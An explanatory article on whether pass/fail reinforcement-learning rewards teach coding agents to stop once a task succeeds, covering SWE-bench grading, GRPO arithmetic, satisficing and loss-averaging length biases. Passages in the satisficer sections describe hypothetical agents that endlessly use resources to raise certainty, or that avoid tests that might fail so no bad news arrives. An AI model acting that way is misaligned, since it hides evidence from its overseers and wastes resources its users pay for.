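# Do pass/fail rewards teach AI agents to stop when a task succeeds?

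## Pass/fail rewards, agents and what counts as stopping

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the output goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Many developers train agents by trial and error with a pass/fail reward. The agent attempts a task, a checker inspects the result, and the attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Nothing else affects the score, so a successful attempt scores 1 whether the agent finishes in ten steps or fifty.

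A pass/fail reward leaves open when the agent learns to stop. It might learn to stop once the task succeeds, since further work doesn't raise the reward, or to keep checking, since that doesn't lower it. It might also learn to quit at the first encouraging sign. The difference matters to whoever pays for the computing. As *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) points out, every extra step means another model call over a growing input, and more work also risks breaking code that was already right.

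### One coding task from issue to grade

Software repair is a convenient example because the checker is an ordinary set of tests. The usual format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an "issue" (a bug report or feature request) that the project's maintainers later resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The maintainers' own patches changed about 33 lines on average, so a large part of the work is finding the code that needs to change.

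*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows part of one such run, on the mathematics library SymPy. The agent has opened a 3,093-line file that sorts equations into types. One branch of the code assigns a type without checking that all the powers in the equation match. The agent briefly notes that the check is missing, then replaces four lines to add it.

Before making an edit like this, the agent typically searches for the relevant file, reads it, and perhaps writes a small script that reproduces the bug. After the edit it runs a self-test, which is any test the agent runs during its own attempt and whose result it sees. For the SymPy bug, that could be the project's existing test suite or a new script that feeds in an equation with mixed powers. If the output looks wrong, the agent edits again; otherwise it may submit or keep working.

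Grading happens after the agent has finished. In the training pipeline that PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL* documents, the software starts a fresh container (a clean, isolated copy of the project), applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which the agent does not see and which decide the reward or benchmark score. Some of these tests failed before the maintainers' fix and passed after it, and they check whether the patch repairs the bug. The rest passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch has broken nothing. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 tests of this second kind per task. The patch must pass every hidden test. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run that yields no valid patch all count equally as failures.

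The same tests can serve as the reward in training. According to Together AI, a coding agent called DeepSWE received a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selected sample of the tests within five minutes, and 0 if any test failed or time ran out.

### Stopping is something the agent does

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a series of decisions that ends when the model produces a special end token or uses up its token budget. The model gives the end token some probability at every step, as it does every other token in its vocabulary, and training can raise or lower that probability.

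For an agent, the end token usually closes only a single turn, and the loop then continues. Ending the run takes a specific action. The *DeepSWE Preview* model card lists three tools for running shell commands, searching, and editing files, and a fourth, "Finish/Submit", which the model calls when it has decided that the issue is resolved. In mini-SWE-agent, a small program for running coding agents, the model submits by printing a fixed completion phrase, followed by the patch in the version that EvalScope's *swe bench verified mini agentic* documents. In both systems, the agent can submit or do something else at each step, so when it stops depends on how probable the submit action is, given everything that has happened in the run so far.

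Some runs end without the agent choosing to stop. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) lists reaching a cost or step limit as the other way for a run to finish. In the original SWE-agent experiments, the software submitted whatever edits existed once a run had spent more than $4. Such a run can still earn a reward of 1. Anyone measuring when agents stop therefore has to separate the runs that the agent ended from those that hit a limit, or the average will partly reflect the limit.

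### Where the reward came from

The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on rewards computed by a test, a checker or a comparison with a known answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models. *Tulu 3* adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network (a "reward model") scores each answer, by replacing that network with a verification function. The function gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, on roughly 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts. *Tulu 3* also penalized one kind of failure to stop, deducting 10 points when a response reached the length limit without an end token.

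*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), but still scored answers with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) combined GRPO with rule-based rewards, checking mathematics answers against the known result and running code against test cases. A second component rewarded putting the reasoning inside the required tags, so the reward was not purely pass/fail. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its responses also grew steadily longer during training, with more verification and more alternative approaches, though Liu and colleagues argue that a bias in GRPO's arithmetic may account for part of the growth.

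*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a standard way to train large language models after their initial training on text, and reports that most such systems use GRPO or a close relative. According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Pass/fail rewards suit long agent tasks less well than mathematics problems. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) reported that even the best models of the time failed such tasks so often that there was too little reward to learn from. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions two more problems. The reward typically arrives only at the end of a long sequence of actions, which makes it hard to tell which action was responsible for it, and flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same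 code, add noise.

### One GRPO update, worked through

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the model during training. For each task GRPO samples a group of rollouts, scores each one, and computes its advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

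DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question, but four are enough to show the mechanism. The four attempts at the SymPy bug below are invented, though the quick fix and the checked fix follow a comparison that Cim and colleagues use.

| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | Makes the right edit at step 10 and submits at once | 1 | +1 |
| Checked fix | Makes the same edit at step 10, then spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, reading the code that calls the function and reviewing its changes | 1 | +1 |
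| Half fix | Makes an edit that handles only the equation quoted in the issue, sees that equation work, and submits | 0 | −1 |
| Broken fix | Makes the right edit at step 10, then tidies a neighbouring line and breaks an equation type that used to work | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each success gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure gets −1. The update raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the quick fix, including the early submission. It does the same for the checked fix, where the forty steps of rechecking get the same +1 as the edit that repaired the bug. (Some versions of GRPO also divide by the rollout's length, which changes how strongly the update affects each token.) *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of unit-test feedback, which cannot effectively tell two successful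 runs apart. Similarly, in the broken fix, the correct edit at step 10 gets the same −1 as the tidying that ruined it.

An advantage also depends on the other rollouts in the group. If only one of the four had passed, the mean reward would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success would get an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four pass, every advantage is zero, and Plyusov and colleagues note that such a group provides no learning signal. That would be true even if one of the four had taken 11 steps and another 200.

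### Three behaviours the reward might produce

The quick fix is an example of stopping at success. The agent repairs the bug, has whatever evidence it needs, and submits. Such an agent resembles what decision theorists call a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough and does not look for a better or surer one.

The checked fix looks like over-insurance, meaning checks, retries or other work done after the task is solved that add little or nothing to the chance of passing. Calling it that requires evidence that the extra work added so little. Some checking after an edit is reasonable, as Cim and colleagues accept, because the agent cannot see the benchmark's tests and has only its own evidence to go on. Forty steps that had a fair chance of exposing a mistake would be sensible caution even if they found none this time. Some extra checks may also have causes other than the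 reward. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) notes that mini-SWE-agent's prompt explicitly asks the model to test edge cases before it finishes.

Premature stopping means ending a run before the task is done, often because a weak check has passed. The half fix is an example. During the run, premature stopping may be hard to tell from stopping at success, since in both cases the agent makes an edit, sees an encouraging result and submits. The difference is whether the patch is right, which the agent can't observe directly.

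In the broken fix example, the agent had a patch that would have earned a reward of 1, but it kept working and broke the patch.

### Solved, believed solved, accepted

"Success" can mean three different things, and each can happen without the others. The task is solved when the patch resolves the issue and breaks nothing else. The agent believes the task is solved when the evidence in its own run points that way. Researchers can't observe this belief directly, so they rely on outward signs such as a passing self-test or the submission itself. The grader accepts the task when the hidden tests pass, and only this result affects the reward.

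An agent can treat a patch as correct when the grader will reject it. *Done, But Still Working* counts a command as a self-test if it runs the repository's tests after the agent has changed something, and as a pass if the output reports passing tests and no failures. Such a pass doesn't show that the bug is fixed, because the repository's tests date from before the fix and can all pass on a patch that leaves the bug in place. The half fix passed an even weaker check, which tested a single equation copied from the issue.

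In the checked fix, the reverse gap starts at step 10, when the patch would already pass but the agent has no way to know it. Cim and colleagues find this moment by saving the patch after every step and running the official tests on the saved copies after the run ends. The agent never sees the results. Their "first correct patch" is the first one the grader would accept, and an agent that keeps working after producing it may lack the evidence to stop.

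Tests can also accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench and found that some were wrong but had passed because the tests were weak. If the SymPy task had similarly weak tests, the half fix would have earned a 1 and training would have reinforced the early exit. DeepSWE's training allowed five minutes for tests that get thirty in the official evaluation, so a correct patch with slow tests could score 0. The update would then make the agent less likely to submit that patch, even though it was right to do so.

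In some set-ups, an agent's belief that it has succeeded nearly always matches whether its work will be accepted. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), when a test runner is available, the agent can run the task's target tests itself, and when they all pass, the tool returns an instruction to submit. The software also blocks submission until the agent has tested its latest edits. The agent therefore needs very little judgement about when to stop, and stopping promptly would be poor evidence of how it behaves when the tests are hidden.

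## Working out what a pass/fail reward asks for

Reinforcement learning pushes up an agent's average reward, so the average is the place to start. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does at each step, including when it submits. If the policy passes the hidden tests with probability p, it earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its expected reward is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

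The best policy under a pass/fail reward is therefore the one most likely to pass. A policy that passes 96% of the time beats one that passes 95% of the time, and increasing p is always better, however high it already is.

This means the optimal agent maximizes its chance of success. The reward resembles a satisficer's in giving the same mark to anything good enough, but that threshold applies to the finished patch. The agent has to choose its steps before grading, when it has only some chance of passing, and anything that raises that chance raises the expected reward. An agent working on the SymPy bug gains by making a doubtful patch more likely to pass, but not by making a passing patch more elegant.

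### Simon's satisficer

The idea of satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon doubted that people compare every alternative and pick the best, because they lack the information and computing power to do so. One of his simplifications was a pay-off with only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one, the same form as a pass/fail reward. For example, a man selling his house might count $15,000 as acceptable and, if offers come one at a time, take the first that reaches that price. Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without looking for another.

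Simon's chooser finds a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then looks for an action whose every possible outcome lies in that set. The chooser stops after finding one because, Simon notes, more information cannot improve the choice. The chess player can verify the mate, and the seller already has the offer. A coding agent facing hidden tests rarely has an action like that, because its patch might fail.

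Simon's 1953 draft of the paper includes a rule that fits the agent's situation better, which is to accept any option whose expected pay-off reaches a fixed level k. With a pay-off of 0 or 1, that means submitting once the chance of passing is at least k. An agent using this rule with k = 0.95 would be a true satisficer, and would stop at a 0.96 chance of passing even if another test could raise it to 0.97. But a pass/fail reward doesn't specify k, so it would have to be set some other way.

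### Counting the paperclips

The same issue came up in discussions of how to give a very capable AI a modest goal. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compared two agents whose goal is nine paperclips. One meets its goal when its expected number of paperclips reaches nine, so it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. The other maximizes a bounded utility, which rises with the number of paperclips up to a limit and then stays flat. The bounded agent has no reason to make more, but Armstrong expected it to "obsessively count" the ones it had, because it might have miscounted and ruling that out raises its expected utility.

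Nick Bostrom used a similar example in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading group's summary of the chapter, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by doing nothing.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses the example of the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. The goal is bounded, since the broom doesn't score a point for each bucket. But a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, will use them to raise that probability, because the cauldron might leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares attributes this to maximizing the expected score, which makes a limited task open-ended.

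All three examples assume an agent that actually maximizes its expected score, can never be completely certain it has succeeded, and is not penalized for further effort. They apply to a coding agent only to the extent that it meets these conditions.

### What the replies settled

One reader who questioned the definitions in Armstrong's post proposed a new utility that equals 1 if the old one exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and pointed out that the supposed satisficer is a maximizer of the new utility. This is the pass/fail calculation at the start of this section.

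Another reader suggested penalizing excess, so that the agent's goal is exactly nine paperclips. The reply was that such an agent would build ever more sophisticated ways to check the count. The coding equivalent would be a grader that also rejects patches with unnecessary changes. This would discourage the kind of tidying that broke the fix in the invented SymPy example, but the agent could then also be unsure whether all its changes were necessary.

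A further comment explains how two agents that both seem satisfied with nine paperclips can behave differently. One caps the average number of paperclips at nine, while the other caps the number in each outcome and then takes the average. If both are offered a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, which is ten on average, the first agent accepts, but the second would much rather have nine for certain. A pass/fail reward works like the second agent's cap, because the grader caps every attempt at 1 before training averages the rewards. It therefore doesn't encourage long shots at huge outcomes, but it always encourages more reliability.

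Armstrong's title refers to a separate claim, that a satisficer able to rewrite its own code might turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer's decisions do at least as well by the same measure. In a commenter's example, Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine and can refuse them to get ten. If she accepts anything satisfactory, she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she commits to maximizing, she expects nine, which meets her target. Critics objected that the example switches between two meanings of "satisficer". Armstrong came to regard the dispute as largely linguistic, because a satisficer in one sense tends to become a maximizer and in the other sense already is one.

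Sally's problem matters for coding agents even if they don't rewrite themselves. Suppose a task has four parts that all have to work, and the agent moves on from each when it is 95% sure. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, which may be well short of satisfactory even though the agent was satisfied with each part.

The idea of a satisficer also leaves open what it does when it has two ways of satisfying its goal, a question another commenter raised. An agent with k = 0.95 can submit at 0.96, or reread the code for forty harmless steps and then submit at 0.96. Both are good enough, so the threshold doesn't determine which one it does. Simon's chooser stops promptly because it follows an extra rule, which is to take the first satisfactory alternative it finds.

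### When one more check pays

One reply to Armstrong described an agent that does stop. It maximizes its paperclip count minus a penalty for effort, so it stops when a little more effort would add as much to the penalty as to the count. The same reasoning gives a usable rule for the coding agent.

Let R be the reward for passing, p the chance of passing if the agent submits now, and p′ the chance if it does one more check first. Let C be the cost of that check (in steps, seconds or tokens) and λ the cost weight, which converts the cost into units of reward. Submitting now is worth R × p. Checking first is worth R × p′ − λ × C. The second is larger when

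p′ − p > (λ / R) × C

In words, the agent should continue if the gain in success probability exceeds the cost multiplied by its weight, λ, and divided by the reward. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), a study of unnecessary tool calls, derives the same inequality for a model choosing between calling a tool and answering from memory. With an ordinary pass/fail reward, λ is zero, so any gain justifies the check. The paper's example is a gain of 10^−4, or one extra success in 10,000 attempts.

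A check can produce a gain only if it changes what the agent submits. If the agent reruns a deterministic test on identical code, it learns nothing, submits the same patch, and p′ equals p. A pass/fail reward neither favours nor discourages that rerun. Diagnosing over-insurance therefore involves separating repeated checks that the reward reinforces, because they occasionally catch an error, from idle checks that persist only because they carry no penalty.

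The inequality covers only the next check, so an agent that follows it may submit too early. Suppose the agent could write a script that reproduces the bug. Writing the script uses resources equivalent to 0.02 units of reward and doesn't change the patch, so it isn't worthwhile by itself. Running it uses another 0.02 but raises the chance of passing by 0.09, so the two steps together are worthwhile. The agent should therefore compare submitting now with the best available plan for continuing. Simon worked out this kind of rule for the house seller in an appendix. The best acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect if he refuses that day and acts optimally afterwards. If the house is sure to sell by some final day, he can calculate the prices by working backwards from that day.

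### A worked example

Suppose the agent has a patch with an 0.80 chance of passing. Each further check includes whatever edits it prompts. It repairs half of the remaining errors, and in 1% of cases where the patch was right it breaks it. The new chance is then

p′ = 0.99 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

These figures are invented, but the pattern of shrinking gains is plausible. The last column below subtracts a penalty of 0.02 per check, with R set to 1.

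| Checks done | Chance of passing | Gain from the latest check | Chance minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | – | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.892 | 0.092 | 0.872 |
| 2 | 0.937 | 0.045 | 0.897 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.022 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.011 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.005 | 0.875 |

With that penalty per check, the agent should stop after three checks, because the third adds 0.022, slightly more than the penalty, and the fourth would add only 0.011. If the penalty were 0.05, the agent should check once, and at 0.10 it should submit immediately.

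If checks carry no penalty, each one raises the chance of success, so stopping never beats doing one more. The chance approaches a ceiling of 0.5 / 0.51, or about 0.980, where repairs and breakages balance. The gains soon become tiny, however. The eleventh check adds about 0.00007, or roughly one extra success in 14,000 attempts.

When checking carries no penalty and the number of steps is unlimited, no best policy exists. Stopping one check later is always slightly better, but an agent that never stops never submits and so earns nothing. If the number of steps is limited, the best policy is to keep checking and submit on the last allowed step.

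The example also assumes that every remaining error is equally easy to find. Suppose half of the initial errors come from misreading the issue, and the agent's tests can't reveal them because the agent would write the same misreading into the tests. With successive checks, the chance of passing then rises from 0.800 to 0.842, 0.863 and 0.873, approaching a limit of about 0.882. At 0.02 per check, the agent should now stop after two checks. It should check less than in the original example even though its patch is worse, because each check is worth doing only if it can fix enough of the remaining errors.

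A fixed confidence target might also make an agent stop, but the agent would have to apply it to whole plans instead of single steps. The forum thread *only optimize to 95* discusses asking the broom to be only 95% sure that its container is full. In one precise version of this rule, the agent acts only if the action brings the chance of success to at least 95%, and does nothing if the chance is already that high. The person who proposed it noticed that such an agent would refuse a useful step from 50% to 55%. In the table, it would refuse the first check because that check reaches only 0.892, even though three checks in a row would pass the target.

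The thread's other version pays 1 if the agent's estimated chance of success is at least 95% at a set time, and 0 otherwise. This is also a pass/fail reward, but it depends on the agent's confidence, so the agent maximizes it by making high confidence as likely as possible. Someone in the discussion under Armstrong's post warns that an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below a threshold could blind itself after reaching the threshold, so that no bad news would arrive. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be to avoid any test that might fail.

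### How much the agent can see of the grader

Now suppose the agent can check whether its patch passes by running the real grader whenever it likes, as in the earlier set-up where a tool runs the task's target tests. Before the tests pass, more work is worthwhile. After they pass, the chance of success is 1, and Simon's chooser would have nothing left to learn. Further harmless work then leaves the reward unchanged. Any penalty for extra work, however small, would make stopping the better choice. So would a risk of damage, unless the agent could rerun the grader and undo the harm.

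If the grader is hidden, as in the worked example, extra checks can lower the agent's chance of scoring 0. The added steps don't reduce its reward, so it benefits from checking until further checks no longer lower that chance. The forty steps of rechecking in the SymPy example found nothing, but they could still have been the best policy, because the same steps would have led the agent to fix other patches that looked just as good but were wrong.

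Extra work can also break more than it repairs. If a round of work repairs a fraction r of wrong patches and breaks a fraction b of right ones, it helps only while

p < r / (r + b)

The threshold is 0.980 in the worked example, but about 0.71 for an agent that repairs 5% of its wrong patches and breaks 2% of its right ones. If that agent has a 0.80 chance of passing, another round lowers it to 0.794, so the pass/fail reward favours stopping immediately, even without a cost penalty. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Zeng and colleagues found that tools lowered most models' accuracy on arithmetic questions that they usually got right without tools.

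The threshold depends on how good the patch is, which the agent has to estimate. Zeng and colleagues stress that a model acts on its own estimate of success, not the true probability. Suppose a patch has a 0.990 chance of passing but the agent puts it at 0.80, with the repair and breakage rates of the worked example. The agent expects another check to raise the chance of passing by 0.092, when it would actually lower it by about 0.005. The agent would therefore keep working, and a reward with no penalty for extra steps would correct this only through the occasional broken patch. An overconfident agent may instead stop too soon, because it believes a poor patch is nearly certain to pass and sees little to gain from testing it.

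### Limits that act as costs

Few agents can take unlimited steps, even when the reward doesn't depend on the number of steps. In response to the endless counting in Armstrong's post, some commenters said that one would normally limit such an agent's time and resources. Training systems already have such limits. The software may end a run after a fixed number of steps, when the conversation no longer fits in the context window (the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once), or when time runs out. Zeng and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 16 rounds of tool calls in training.

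The effect of such a limit on the incentive depends on how the software scores a run that reaches it. If the software submits whatever edits exist, as SWE-agent's did, the limit ends the checking, but the agent's only reason to finish earlier is that the limit might interrupt it with the patch half-edited. If the software instead scores an unfinished run as 0, each extra check risks losing a reward the agent could have had by submitting sooner.

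The risk fits easily into the rule. Let h be the chance that one more check takes the run over the limit and forfeits the reward. Checking first then succeeds with probability (1 − h) × p′, so with no other cost it pays only if

h < (p′ − p) / p′

In the worked example, the agent can tolerate a risk of about 10% for the first check, 2.3% for the third and 1.1% for the fourth. A constant 2% risk per check would therefore make it stop after three checks, as the explicit penalty of 0.02 did.

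The risk is unlikely to be constant. An agent with 16 rounds can use the first few almost safely, and the danger is concentrated near the end. A hard limit like this teaches an agent to finish before the limit, not to stop when the task is done. An agent that needs three rounds for an easy bug still has little reason to leave the other 13 unused. Under a limit on total time or text, a single slow test suite or very long output can use up much of what remains, so an agent that can't predict this has reason to keep a margin. Explicit penalties for resource use instead reduce the reward with every step, including the early ones.

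### The best policy and the trained agent

A trained agent may not learn the highest-scoring policy described above. Soares illustrates the general problem with natural selection, which selected strictly for genetic fitness but produced humans who care about love, good food and much else, and who use birth control. He expects a powerful system trained as a black box to end up with a goal that tracks the training objective in the training environment but departs from it elsewhere. This is an argument by analogy about systems far more capable than those of 2017. It doesn't show whether a coding agent will check too much or too little, but it does show that the reward alone isn't enough to predict an agent's behaviour.

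The worked example gives a more mundane reason for the same caution. A training run that compares 16 attempts at each task has almost no chance of detecting a gain of one success in 14,000. An agent might therefore stop after six or seven checks because training could not detect the benefit of an eighth, even though continuing is optimal under the formula. It might also keep checking long after the checks stop helping, because the reward does not penalize extra ones. Two policies that pass equally often are equally good under a pass/fail reward, so which one the model learns depends on other influences, such as its habits from earlier training, the instructions in its prompt, and the arithmetic of the training algorithm.

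## Working out what the training algorithm adds

The training algorithm uses rewards to change the model's token probabilities, and how it calculates those changes can make responses longer or shorter even when the reward ignores length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice and changed only the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a closely related algorithm.

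Most of the work on this is on models that answer math problems in a single response, so length here means the number of tokens. For an agent, the extra length may be extra steps.

### The push towards length

Responses get longer on average when the model becomes less likely to produce the end token. *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives whether a GRPO update raises or lowers that probability.

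A rollout of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue the response and one that ends it. If the rollout's advantage is A, the update adds A × (L − 1) in favour of continuing and A in favour of ending, a balance of A × (L − 2). The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the −2 terms cancel in the group's total:

push towards length = sum of A × L over the group

With a pass/fail reward this simplifies. Let N be the number of rollouts in the group and μ the share that pass. The standard deviation of the rewards is then σ = √(μ × (1 − μ)). Each correct rollout has the advantage (1 − μ) / σ and each incorrect one has −μ / σ. There are N × μ correct rollouts and N × (1 − μ) incorrect ones, so the total becomes

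push = N × σ × (mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of incorrect rollouts)

A positive push favours longer responses and a negative push favours shorter ones. Han and colleagues call GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of whatever relation between length and correctness already exists in the model's samples. Training lengthens responses if the correct rollouts happen to be longer and shortens them if the correct rollouts happen to be shorter.

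The derivation assumes that every token in the group carries equal weight in the loss, apart from its advantage. It also assumes that every rollout finishes with an end token, so none has hit the length limit.

The count also treats all continuing tokens alike. In the middle of a sentence, the end token has almost no chance of appearing, so making the next word more likely there hardly affects when the response ends. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size. The direction is exactly right if the model ends its response with the same probability h after every token, because the gradient update then moves the log-odds of ending in proportion to −h × push. Real models are much more likely to end at some points than at others, so an update can make stopping more likely at one point and less likely at another, and the formula gives only the net effect.

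### Eight rollouts

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for a task. Four are correct and average 1,200 tokens, and four are incorrect and average 1,000. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so the push is 8 × 0.5 × (1,200 − 1,000) = +800. If the two averages are swapped, the push is −800. In the table below, the gap stays at 200 tokens and the number of correct rollouts varies.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | σ | Push if the correct ones are longer | Push if the correct ones are shorter |
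|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | +800 | −800 |
| 6 | 0.43 | +693 | −693 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +529 | −529 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two averages matter. Four correct rollouts of 1,200 tokens each give the same push as two of 400 and two of 2,000.

The same count extends roughly to an agent's steps, since at each step the agent either submits or does something else. The extension is only rough because steps differ in how many tokens they contain. In the invented SymPy group, the quick fix submits at step 11 and the checked fix at step 51, an average of 31. If the two failed runs submit at steps 9 and 13, they average 11, and the push is 4 × 0.5 × (31 − 11) = +40, towards longer runs. If the agent instead got lost in both failed runs and submitted after 60 steps, the push is −58, towards shorter runs. The successful runs are identical in both cases, so what the agent learns about run length can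 depend on how long the failed runs are.

### When every rollout passes

When all eight rollouts pass, every advantage is again zero, regardless of the rollouts' lengths, so a task that the agent always solves provides no training signal to stop or to continue.

Groups in which all eight attempts pass become common as the agent improves. If attempts are independent, they make up about 43% of groups when the agent passes a task 90% of the time, 72% when it passes 96% of the time, and 92% when it passes 99% of the time. The easiest tasks, where an agent could most safely learn to finish early, therefore drop out of training first. The agent's stopping habits on those tasks then come from its earlier training and from what it learns on harder tasks that it still sometimes fails.

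Some versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. When the advantages are zero, only that penalty remains. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The rewards stayed at zero, and the model quickly collapsed to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses incur a smaller KL penalty. In a second run, on eight easier problems, progress stalled once the model solved them all. Shorter outputs alone therefore don't show that an agent has learned when to stop, since the model's outputs shrank in the first run without it solving any problems.

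### How the loss averages over tokens

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over rollouts, so each rollout has the same total weight and each token in a long rollout counts for less. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) call this "Sample Avg" in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. Their "Token Avg" divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. Han and colleagues use token averaging, and their formula depends on it.

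With sample averaging, each rollout's contribution to the push becomes A × (L − 2) / L, which equals A − 2A / L. The A terms add up to zero across the group, leaving

push with sample averaging = −2 × (sum of A / L over the group)

Length now enters as 1 / L, so the shortest rollouts matter most. This can reverse the direction of the push, as the invented groups below show. Each group has four correct and four incorrect rollouts. The two kinds of push are in different units, so only their signs can be compared.

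| Correct rollouts (tokens) | Incorrect rollouts (tokens) | Token averaging | Sample averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400, 2,000, 2,000 | 1,000 each | +800, longer | −0.004, shorter |
| 1,000 each | 400, 400, 2,000, 2,000 | −800, shorter | +0.004, longer |

In the top row, the correct rollouts are longer on average, so token averaging favours length. Sample averaging gives more weight to the endings of the two 400-token successes, so it favours stopping early. In the bottom row, sample averaging strongly discourages the endings of the two quick failures and barely discourages those of the two long ones, so responses grow.

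*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, by Liu and colleagues, identified this weighting as a bias. It favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones, because a long failure spreads its penalty over more tokens. The paper proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response length. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with a plain 1-or-0 reward, responses lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under the original GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward began to rise more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited that growth, and the model's incorrect responses on the test benchmarks were much shorter.

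Fatemi and colleagues dispute the explanation because a longer response increases the number of terms in the sum as well as the number it is divided by. This holds for the continuing tokens, whose combined weight stays close to 1 at any length. But each response has only one end token, so that token's weight shrinks as the response grows. Fatemi and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in a different way, by showing that a negative advantage makes the end token less likely and that, of two correct responses with similar starting probabilities, the shorter generally gets the stronger reinforcement.

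Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, σ. If tokens are otherwise weighted equally, the push becomes N × σ² × (difference in mean length). For a 200-token gap, the push is 400 when four of the eight rollouts are correct and 175 when seven are. With the division, those figures are 800 and 529. Dividing by σ therefore gives nearly solved tasks more influence over length than they would have without it.

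You can't tell from an algorithm's name which kind of averaging it uses. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. All five divided the loss by response length, although the published PPO objective does not. The code may have changed since then, but anyone trying to explain a change in run length should check the line that averages the loss.

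### PPO and the λ setting

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) uses a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward after each token. It computes advantages from the errors in those predictions, so it doesn't need to compare rollouts within a group. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much each error affects the advantages of earlier tokens.

Let R be the final reward minus the value network's last prediction. The last token gets an advantage of R, the token before it gets λ × R, the one before that λ² × R, and so on. For a long response, these add up to about R / (1 − λ). At the common setting λ = 0.95, the total is about 20 × R, so the average over a response of T tokens is about 20 × R / T. A failed response with R = −0.4 therefore has an average advantage of about −0.008 if it has 1,000 tokens and −0.004 if it has 2,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that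 PPO with λ below 1 favours longer responses when R is negative and shorter ones when R is positive.

With λ = 1, every token gets roughly R, so the average no longer depends on length. But errors in the value network's predictions then accumulate over the response. Fatemi and colleagues found that this made training noisier and recommend keeping λ below 1.

Their theorem assumes a nonzero final reward, so it doesn't directly cover failures under a pass/fail reward, which receive 0. Their PPO runs used +1 for a correct answer in the required box, −0.5 for an incorrect boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer. A reward of 0 can still produce a negative R. For example, if the value network predicted 0.4 just before the end, R is −0.4. If the network has learned that the task will fail and predicts 0, R is 0 and the effect disappears.

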